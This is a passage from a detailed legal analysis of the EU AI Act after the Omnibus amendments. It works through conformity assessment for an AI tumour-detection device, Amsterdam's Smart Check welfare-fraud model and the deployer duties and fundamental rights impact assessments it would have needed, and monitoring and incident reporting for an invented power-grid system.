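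The developer still pays the notified body directly but apparently no longer chooses it. This removes part of the conflict of interest that remains for the stadium software, because a body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission, not the developer. The rule would make sense for other biometric systems too, although the Commission would need more staff to run it.

The arrangement is confusing if the developer sells its tool to the police. Article 43(1) makes the national market surveillance authority act as the notified body, while Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible and requires the Commission to use a designated notified body. The exceptions to the AI Office's competence cover systems that police forces provide themselves, but not systems that they buy. The Commission could perhaps entrust the assessment to the national authority, but Article 75 does not make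 clear that this authority counts as a designated body.

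## An AI medical device: one assessment under two laws

A company sells software that examines breast scans and marks areas that may contain a tumour. A radiologist decides what to do about each mark. Software with a medical purpose is a medical device under EU law, so the company must already comply with the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745. From August 2028 it must also comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules.

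The AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, two bodies of member state representatives, have issued official questions and answers on applying the two laws together (MDCG, 2025). This guidance is not binding, and some of its answers predate the Omnibus. For example, it applies the exemption for systems already on the market to each individual unit, but the exemption now covers all units of the same type and model.

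### Why the software is high-risk

Article 6(1) applies when an AI system is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside assessment.

The tumour software is a product in its own right. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system qualifies if it is on the market independently, has its own intended purpose and comes directly under a law in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation.

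The software's risk class determines whether it needs an outside assessment. The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Its Rule 11 puts software for diagnosis in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Most class I devices do not need assessment by a notified body, but all devices in higher classes do, so the tumour software is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act does not raise a device's class.

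A hospital that develops the same software for its own patients can avoid high-risk status. Device law exempts in-house devices from outside assessment under certain conditions, so MDCG concludes that they are not high-risk under Article 6(1). A missed tumour is just as dangerous there, and MDCG promises further guidance on in-house AI because of the risks.

### Safety components

The tumour software is high-risk whether or not it is a safety component. The definition of a safety component matters for AI inside a larger product, such as a scanner. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The old text referred to a "safety function" without defining it.

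Three hypothetical scanner functions show how this works with the exclusion for assistance, performance and quality control in Article 6(1a) and the limit on that exclusion in Article 6(1b).

| AI function | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the scan if the radiation dose gets too high | Yes | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Removes visual noise to make images sharper | Probably | Its purpose is better performance, but a malfunction could erase a small tumour |
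| Predicts when the scanner will be free | Probably not | A failure would normally cause only a delay |

The new definition probably changes less than it seems to. The European Commission's May draft still quotes the old definition, but it already interprets "safety function" in this way and excludes comfort and performance. It also keeps the test of what happens after a failure. In the draft's example, AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only optimises heating schedules is not.

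Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1) if it needs an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### One procedure for both laws

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the company follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, during which the notified body also checks the device against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The body also audits the quality management system against Article 17. The rules on access to data and models, and on retraining, are the same as for face-recognition software.

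Article 8(2) lets the company build the AI Act's tests, reports and documents into those it already has for device law. It needs only one technical file. MDCG strongly encourages companies to do this, but combining the documents does not remove any requirement. The company cannot use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as the provider of the ranking tool might, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

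The notified body may issue a certificate without reading the tumour software's file, because the sampling rules of device law still apply, as MDCG confirms. For class IIa, the body examines at least one representative device in each category, and for class IIb at least one in each generic group. If the company makes several similar products, the body may examine one of the others instead. Sampling makes sense if similar devices fail in similar ways, which is doubtful for AI because two programs with the same purpose may have been trained on very different scans.

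The two laws also have separate rules on changes. If the software keeps learning after release, the company can specify the planned changes in the technical file and have the notified body assess them at the start. MDCG then considers them neither a substantial modification under the AI Act nor a change to the certified device under device law.

Some other product laws, such as the toy safety regulation for certain toys, let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. A toy with AI as a safety component can still be high-risk. In that case, its manufacturer may use this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Yet Article 43(3) also states that a manufacturer does not have to choose outside assessment just because its product contains high-risk AI. These two rules will be hard to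 reconcile if the AI standards are still missing in August 2028.

### What the AI Act adds to the device file

| Evidence | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance | A clinical evaluation showing that the software is safe, accurate and clinically relevant | Metrics and thresholds set before testing; checks for effects on fundamental rights |
| Representative data | Clinical data that represent the intended use | Quality criteria for training and validation data as well as test data; a search for bias |
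| Human oversight | A design that reduces errors by users; information about any special training they need | Ways for the radiologist to supervise and override the software, suited to its risk and autonomy |

Suppose a clinical study includes 100 women, each with one tumour, and the software finds 92 of the tumours. It finds 78 of the 80 tumours in women aged 50 or over, but only 14 of the 20 in younger women. The overall detection rate is 92%, but the rate for younger women is 70%. Because the study includes just 20 younger women, the true rate for that group could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%.

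A good clinical evaluation should find this problem even without the AI Act. MDCG treats adequate samples of each age group, sex and ethnicity as fundamental to clinical evaluation, partly because they help identify groups for which a model performs badly. The AI Act makes the cause easier to find, because Article 10 applies to the training scans and the notified body can ask to see them. The notified body might discover, for example, that only 3% of the scans came from women under 50.

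The company could then add more scans and retrain the model, or restrict the intended purpose to women aged 50 or over. Restricting the purpose might satisfy both laws, since the data would then represent the intended patients, but younger women would not benefit from the software.

The two laws overlap more on human oversight. Device law already requires manufacturers to make a product safe by design as far as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and finally give users safety information. MDCG accepts that human oversight can be part of this process, but warns that more human control is not always safer. For example, a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if that would put the patient at risk. The radiologist can safely reject any mark the tumour software makes, but a tumour it fails to mark is a harder problem because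 there is nothing on the screen to override.

### Notified bodies during the transition

The European Union's amending law lets notified bodies for medical devices temporarily assess AI without a separate designation, but only if the authorities have already checked their independence, professional competence and AI expertise under product law. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If the relevant product law provides for it, a body can apply once under both laws and go through one joint assessment.

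According to a recital, the temporary power ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices. If so, the power mainly helps companies that want an assessment well before they need one. But Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applications, not an end date for the power, so a body could argue that it may keep using the power while its application is pending.

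DNV, a notified body based in Norway, told Medical Device Network that its capacity was already stretched under device law while standards for AI were still emerging. It also saw closer alignment of the two laws as a chance to streamline assessments.

### Switching off duplicated requirements

Article 2(13), which the Omnibus added, allows the Commission to limit duties that duplicate product law. This power applies only to duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, and only for products under Section A of Annex I. The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty being limited, and the limit must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must specify which systems and duties are affected in delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament or the Council can block such an act.

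For the tumour software, parts of the quality management system could plausibly qualify, because device law already requires such a system. The rules on training data and automatic logs are much less likely to qualify. Risk management is harder to judge. Device law may protect patients' safety just as well, but Article 9 of the AI Act also covers fundamental rights. The word "or" in Article 2(13) might allow the Commission to compare safety alone, though the condition on overall protection makes it difficult to ignore fundamental rights.

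The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine their procedures under the two laws, and it must request standards that help them comply with both.

### Machinery's separate regime

The legislators went further for machinery by moving it to Section B of Annex I, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. For example, if a factory robot has a camera system that stops the arm when a person comes near, its manufacturer will follow the machinery regulation. The AI requirements that the Commission adds to that regulation must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. They must also ensure a consistent level of protection. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

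The robot's manufacturer will therefore have one main law to follow, while the tumour software's provider has two. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, which sets the deployer's duties, so the AI Act will not require the factory to assign trained people to oversee the robot. Workplace safety law still applies.

### Whether medical devices will follow

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that December, would also revise device law and move medical devices within Annex I of the AI Act. The high-risk requirements would then not apply to devices unless a further Commission act made specific requirements applicable, according to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told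 RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the requirements would in effect move into device law.

How much protection remained would depend on those later acts. Another law firm, Gleiss Lutz, notes that the proposal requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts those acts. For machinery, the Commission has a deadline and a list of articles to reflect.

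In May 2026 Parliament and the Council agreed to keep medical devices in Section A, and Gleiss Lutz concludes that they will not be moved. That conclusion may be premature, because device law is being revised in a separate bill. Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text of that bill, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In September, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could still take devices out of the AI Act. The Council adopted its position on 8 December, and TÜV-Verband criticised that position in *Medizinprodukte* for reducing independent testing and AI safety requirements. The association's members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in the outcome.

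Some software could leave the high-risk category even if devices stay in Section A. Baker McKenzie (2025) reports that the proposal would put some medical software in a lower class. Software that no longer needed a notified body would no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1). This seems more likely for an app that helps patients manage their own condition than for a tumour detector, because a missed tumour can be fatal.

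### The dispute over duplication

Manufacturers mainly complain that they must prove similar things twice. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with both laws would make regulation more complex and delay access to the market. Delay can harm patients as well as companies. If the tumour software finds cancers that radiologists miss, some women will be diagnosed later with each extra month of assessment.

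The legislators reply in a recital to the Omnibus that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it because it addresses risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on models. The MDCG likewise writes that the device regulations do not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

The tumour software example supports each side on different points. Device law already requires clinical evidence, risk management and a quality management system, and a competent clinical evaluation should reveal the low detection rate in younger women. But device law gives the notified body less help when it looks for the cause in the training data, and it has no equivalent to the AI Act's explicit rules on automatic logs. The legislators' claim that there is no duplication is also hard to reconcile with Article 2(13), which they adopted in the same law to remove duplicate duties.

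Removing duties one at a time seems better than moving all devices to Section B, because the Commission has to identify equivalent protection for each duty it limits. But the Commission makes this judgement itself, and it has already proposed taking devices out of most of the AI Act. The company may also not learn which duties remain until August 2027, a year before they apply. A year may be too short if it needs a new clinical study.

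## A welfare-fraud model: what the deployer must assess and record

Most of the duties described so far fall on companies that build high-risk systems, but organisations that use such systems have duties too, mainly under Articles 26 and 27. Smart Check, a model the city of Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation, shows what those duties would involve. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023 and then dropped it. The city also gave journalists the model and its test results, so outsiders know far more about it than about most systems of this kind.

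None of the Act's duties applied to Smart Check, because the city ended the project in November 2023, before the Act became law. Under the transition rule for systems that public authorities already use, a city that starts using a similar model today may have until August 2030 to comply.

### How Amsterdam built the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first check. It hoped to investigate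 fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which officials, aided by an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Smart Check's designers therefore left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. They used 15 other characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. They also chose an "explainable boosting machine", a machine-learning method that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score.

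The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The label also depended on the subjective judgement of the staff who handled each case. The model scored every application, and the city sent those that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

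### Four ways to count wrong flags

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

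The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the others merited investigation. Because these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot give both groups equal results on every measure. The ranking tool's provider had the same problem with its shortlist.

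Amsterdam chose the second measure because it considered needless investigations the main harm and thought each group should bear an equal share of them. This is defensible, but it makes the gap look smaller than the third measure does. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged under the city's measure, but 70% more likely under the third, which covers only people whose applications were in order. An honest applicant would probably care more about the 70% figure.

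### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to investigate women and Dutch nationals without cause.

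To correct the model, the designers reweighted the training data. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and they did the reverse among cases that did not. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged both groups about equally often. The designers did not try to correct for other characteristics, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city had not checked whether its model treated parents differently.

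In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Bias returned, but in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, since the training data contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than real applications do. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it is much less clear why the bias changed direction.

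Part of the answer may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.91 to 1.64, so the true rates could be equal. If the model wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the interval would run from about 1.00 to 1.49, which is borderline evidence of a difference.

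The project manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

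### Whether Annex III covers a model that only flags

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A city could argue that Smart Check does none of this, because it only selects applications for a closer look and an employee later decides on the benefit.

The argument is weak, and Smart Check would almost certainly be high-risk. Investigators examine flagged applications to establish whether the applicant is entitled to welfare, and a recital in the Act mentions systems for determining whether beneficiaries are "legitimately entitled" to support. Point 5(b), on credit scoring, has an exception for detecting financial fraud, but point 5(a) does not. The city could not claim the exemption for preparatory tasks either, because using someone's assets and addresses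 to predict whether their application is reliable is profiling.

Amsterdam once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that included education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. If officials set the points by hand, such a scorecard may not be an AI system under Article 3(1), and a city could then avoid the Act by choosing a worse method. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that simple systems can also discriminate and asks for a broad reading of the definition.

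### What the city must do while it uses the system

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself, so under the Act it would also be the provider, with its own conformity assessment and risk management. Article 26 requires a deployer to:

- **Follow the instructions for use.** If the instructions set the threshold at 0.56, the welfare office may not lower it to find more cases.
- **Assign competent overseers.** They need training, support and the authority to reject a flag.
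- **Check the input data, as far as it controls them.** Smart Check took addresses from the population register and assets from the application form. An outdated address could raise an honest applicant's score.
- **Monitor the system.** The city would count wrong flags for each group during use, as it did in the pilot.
- **Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.**

If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules. In Amsterdam, a politician decided to stop the pilot after weighing its results. Under Article 26(5), the city would have had much less choice once it had reason to believe that the model discriminated,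 though it could still have argued about how strong the evidence must be.

The extra year of testing would have needed a different legal basis. Article 60 allows providers to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before release for six months, extendable once by another six. The authority must approve the test plan, and the people involved must generally give informed consent. Welfare applicants may find it hard to refuse consent to the office that decides on their income.

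Article 26(11) also requires the city to tell applicants that they are subject to the system. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. An explainable model makes this explanation easier to give, since staff can tell an applicant which characteristics raised the score. But the right only covers decisions based on the system's output, and the city might argue that it rejected an application because of what investigators found, not because of the score.

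Finally, a public authority must register its use of the system in the EU database. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it. The authority must include summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments in its entry and keep the entry up to date.

Smart Check shows why public records of a model need updating. The city's entry for it in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public database of government algorithms, is titled *Researchworthiness*. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, and it marks the model as out of use. But it still describes Smart Check as fairer and more effective than staff, and does not mention the pilot's results.

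### What employers must tell their workers

Article 26(7) also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to a high-risk AI system before it is first used. For example, a delivery company must do this before it uses software that assigns shifts based on drivers' past performance, which point 4(b) of Annex III covers. The Act does not require the drivers' agreement, although national law may give a works council more say. Job applicants are not yet workers, so an employer that uses AI to rank them must inform them under Article 26(11) instead.

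Amsterdam's caseworkers would have used Smart Check without being subject to it. They would become subject to it if the city judged each caseworker's performance by comparing their decisions with the model's scores. The city would then need to inform the caseworkers too, and would probably be using the model for a second high-risk purpose.

### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 applies to fewer organisations than Article 26. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of the systems in point 5 of Annex III that score people's credit or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). It excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. A city that uses the ranking tool to hire staff must therefore carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, while a supermarket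 chain that uses the same tool on many more applicants need not. CECU, a Spanish consumer organisation, lists this limited scope among its objections in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

A bank that scores loan applicants must carry out the assessment even though it is private. It would describe how the score affects its lending decisions, and might identify recent migrants as a group at risk because they have short credit histories. It then notifies the authority of the results. But private deployers do not have to register their use of a system, so the bank's customers may never see even a summary.

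The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, and it must update the information if it considers that any element has changed (*Article 27*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

### Article 27 applied to Smart Check

Article 27(1) lists six elements. The second column of this table draws on what the city and the journalists have published about the pilot.

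| Element | What Amsterdam could have written | What an authority could question |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the deployer will use the system | Smart Check labels each application. One enforcement employee checks a flagged case, another investigates it, and an employee of the income department decides. | Whether a caseworker also screens each application independently; published accounts of the pilot disagree |
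| (b) Period and frequency of use | A pilot of about three months in 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications | The exact dates: April to July in the city's register entry, June to August according to Lighthouse Reports |
| (c) People and groups likely to be affected | Everyone who applies for welfare, with separate figures by sex, age and nationality | Why parents are missing |
| (d) Specific risks of harm to them | Needless demands for bank statements, summonses and home visits; late payments; more of these for some groups | Why the city measures wrong flags against all applicants and not against honest ones |
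| (e) Human oversight | The three employees in (a), with training and written instructions against relying too much on the model | Whether staff do reject wrong flags |
| (f) Measures if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | A review of bias and accuracy after the pilot, with the option to stop | What result would end the pilot, and how a flagged applicant can complain; the register entry gives only an e-mail address |

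Element (d) would have been the hardest to get right. If the city had written its assessment just before the pilot, it could have reported in good faith that reweighting had removed most of the bias against non-Dutch applicants. The pilot produced a different bias within months. The city would then have had to update the assessment. A limit set in advance under element (f) would have made clear when to stop the pilot.

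None of the six elements requires the city to compare the model with its caseworkers. Amsterdam made that comparison before the pilot, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not repeat it during the pilot because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether applicants are better off when a city drops a biased model.

### The link to the data protection assessment

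EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Amsterdam completed one for Smart Check, along with a separate Dutch assessment of human rights and algorithms. Under Article 27(4), as amended by the Omnibus, a deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment, or copy them into it. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines both assessments in one 64-page document.

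A combined document saves time and also covers two matters that Article 27(1) leaves out. For the data protection assessment, organisations must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

The dispute in Amsterdam centred on proportionality. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, wrote that the experiment should end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. By that estimate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. The city could answer that the model also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt later. A deployer can complete all six elements of Article 27 without addressing either argument.

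Data protection law also requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data if a high risk remains despite the planned measures. Article 27 only requires it to notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, and no one has to approve them.

### The draft template

The AI Office must provide a questionnaire to make the assessment easier. On 16 November 2026 it published a draft, described in the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). An explanatory notice covers which deployers must carry out the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

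The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems and set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for volunteers. Once the template is final, deployers must complete it and submit it to the authority. The European Commission plans an online tool for filling it in.

The public consultation meets one request from ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, which had also asked for guidance on carrying out the assessments. The trial may prove more useful than the comments, because a welfare office that tries to fill in element (d) will soon notice if it lacks the figures, a problem that a commentator may miss because the question looks reasonable.

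### How organisations assess these risks now

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which contributed to the template, has studied current practice. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They also held a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights such systems affect, but these did not cover public benefits.

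None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical problems, and legal or business risks, although some also tested for bias. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Even so, many respondents were optimistic about what the Act could do for rights and responsible innovation.

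These interviews cannot show how common a practice is across the EU, and they took place before the Act's guidance was available. But not one organisation had a structured method, which is striking because people who agree to an interview about fundamental rights probably take more interest in them than most. Amsterdam was unusually thorough compared with these organisations, so its failure is more informative.

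### Whether the assessment becomes form-filling

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, told the journalists that the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and had still pursued "fundamentally a bad idea". The assessments did not stop Smart Check, and the city's data protection officer, a municipal data protection commission and Deloitte all approved it. If a city this careful could complete every form and still go ahead, a less careful one is likely to do the same with a template and an online tool.

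Weak enforcement adds to the problem. Article 99(4) sets fines for breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so penalties for skipping the assessment depend mostly on national law. Member states also decide how far their authorities can fine public bodies. The AI Office can impose fines for any breach of the Act involving the systems it supervises, but it supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group.

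Smart Check is also evidence that written assessments can help. Amsterdam chose a measure, tested the model against it, and tested again on live cases, which gave Groot Wassink the figures he needed to stop the project. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and it used that model until outsiders exposed the bias. Amsterdam's assessments helped to the extent that they led to measurements, so a template that lets deployers describe risks without figures would deserve most of the criticism.

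CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* presents a new guide as a way to turn the assessment duty into meaningful governance. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the assessment into five phases and addresses public authorities in particular.

### A say for the people affected

A recital in the Act suggests that deployers involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but Article 27 does not require it. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA* builds on this recital to propose a participatory assessment process for deployers.

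In Amsterdam, participation improved the model but did not settle whether the city should use one. The Participation Council's comments led the designers to use fewer variables and to drop age. After six months the Participation Council ended its involvement, and the city went ahead anyway. The project's manager thought the Participation Council would never have agreed, because its members feared another scandal. Elected members of the city council had even less influence, since they learned of the pilot only in the month the city planned to start it.

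A deployer could be required to attach the objections of such a committee to its assessment, with a written answer, and include both in the public summary. Amsterdam would then have had to explain publicly, before the pilot, why it thought scoring every applicant was proportionate when about 3% of applications were fraudulent. People have little reason to take part if their views are ignored, but giving the committee a veto would go too far, since it could block a model that treats applicants better than caseworkers do.

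## A power-grid system in use: monitoring, incident reports and inspections

Amsterdam kept counting its model's wrong flags during the pilot, which is how it noticed that the model's bias had changed. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to do this kind of counting once the system is on the market, and calls it post-market monitoring.

In this invented example, a company with 500 employees releases software for electricity networks in February 2028. The software reads sensors on a regional network and switches off lines that a storm has damaged. When demand exceeds the network's capacity, it also selects which districts to disconnect. Its purpose is to prevent harm to people and property, so it is a safety component, and point 2 of Annex III lists safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. The company is the provider, and the grid operator that buys the software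 is the deployer. A national authority supervises both, even if the company built the software on its own general-purpose model, because the EU's amending law excludes critical infrastructure from the AI Office's supervision.

### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the software's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The company must have a plan for this before release, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. The original Act required a binding template. The Omnibus made the template voluntary, which gives companies more room to fit the plan to their product but will make plans harder for authorities to compare.

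The article sets no thresholds. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, a paper on how regulators can learn from the Act's first years, note that for many properties, including accuracy and robustness, experts do not agree on what level counts as compliance. The company therefore has to choose its own limits. Its plan might look like this:

| What the company collects | Where the data come from | Threshold | What the company does |
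|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged lines that the software left switched on | Repair crews' reports, compared with the logs | One line that a person could have touched | Investigates the same day; reopens the risk of electrocution |
| Needless disconnections | The grid operator's inspection after each cut | 7 in 150 cuts | Looks for faulty sensors; repeats the accuracy tests |
| Unusual inputs, including forecasts from other AI systems | Logs | 5% of readings outside the range in the test data | Tests the software on the new range |
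| Cuts that control-room staff reverse | Logs | Twice the rate of the first three months | Interviews staff; revises the instructions |
| Hours without power per household | The grid operator's records and public income statistics | Poorest fifth of districts at 1.5 times the richest fifth | Examines how the software ranks districts; reopens the risk of discrimination |

Suppose 2% of disconnections were needless in the tests before release. The company would then expect three needless disconnections in every 150. If the rate has not changed, seven or more will occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so a threshold of seven rarely causes a false alarm. But if the rate has doubled to 4%, the company has only a 39% chance of seeing seven or more. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but raise more false alarms. For rare events, it is better to add a second test, such as running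 the software every month on recorded storms for which engineers know the right answer.

When the count reaches seven, the company feeds the result back into its risk assessment under Article 9. A plan that only recorded the result would not satisfy that article. If the engineers find, for example, that ice on the sensors causes most of the needless cuts, the company adds ice to its list of risks, estimates how often it will occur, changes the software or the sensors, tests again and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

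Most of the data belong to the grid operator. As the deployer, the operator must monitor the software and inform the provider "where relevant", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about what it must hand over. The provider should settle this in the sales contract, especially for the records of hours without power, which it cannot get anywhere else.

Article 72 also requires the company, where relevant, to analyse how its software interacts with other AI systems. Schnurr (2026) uses a hospital example to show why in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms. If the first system's provider improves the score for elderly patients through a planned update, the alarms may work worse even though nobody has changed the second system.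 The grid software has the same weakness if it relies on another company's demand forecasts.

### Guidance that is still a draft

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and it set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the Commission to issue guidance on this. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. In September 2026 Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Office, still called the guidance a draft.

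The text, reposted as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is unfinished, and several of its lists end in empty brackets. It is still the best indication of how the Commission reads Article 73. According to DLA Piper (2025), many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry.

If the grid operator identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the company, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. The company investigates and reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the company does not answer the grid operator within 24 hours, the grid operator takes over the company's duties.

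### A serious disruption of supply

In November 2028 the software misreads a sensor and leaves an overloaded line switched on. A transformer burns out, and 60,000 households lose power for nine hours, until the grid operator reroutes the supply. A replacement transformer will take two years to arrive.

Under Article 3(49), a disruption of critical infrastructure is a serious incident only if it is serious and irreversible. Power came back the same day, but the Commission's draft counts a disruption as irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available. The burnt-out transformer therefore makes this a serious incident. If the software had needlessly cut off 600,000 households for a whole day without breaking anything, the disruption would have been reversible. It would then have counted only if it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment, even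 though the rule is meant to give early warning.

The deadline is two days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the company does not yet know whether the grid operator can repair the transformer, it should send an incomplete report and add to it later.

However, the company may not have to report the disruption under the AI Act. Article 73(9) limits reports to breaches of fundamental rights if other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties. Two such laws cover electricity: NIS2, on cybersecurity, and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Under NIS2, the grid operator gives an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The European Commission concludes in its draft that, for electricity, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

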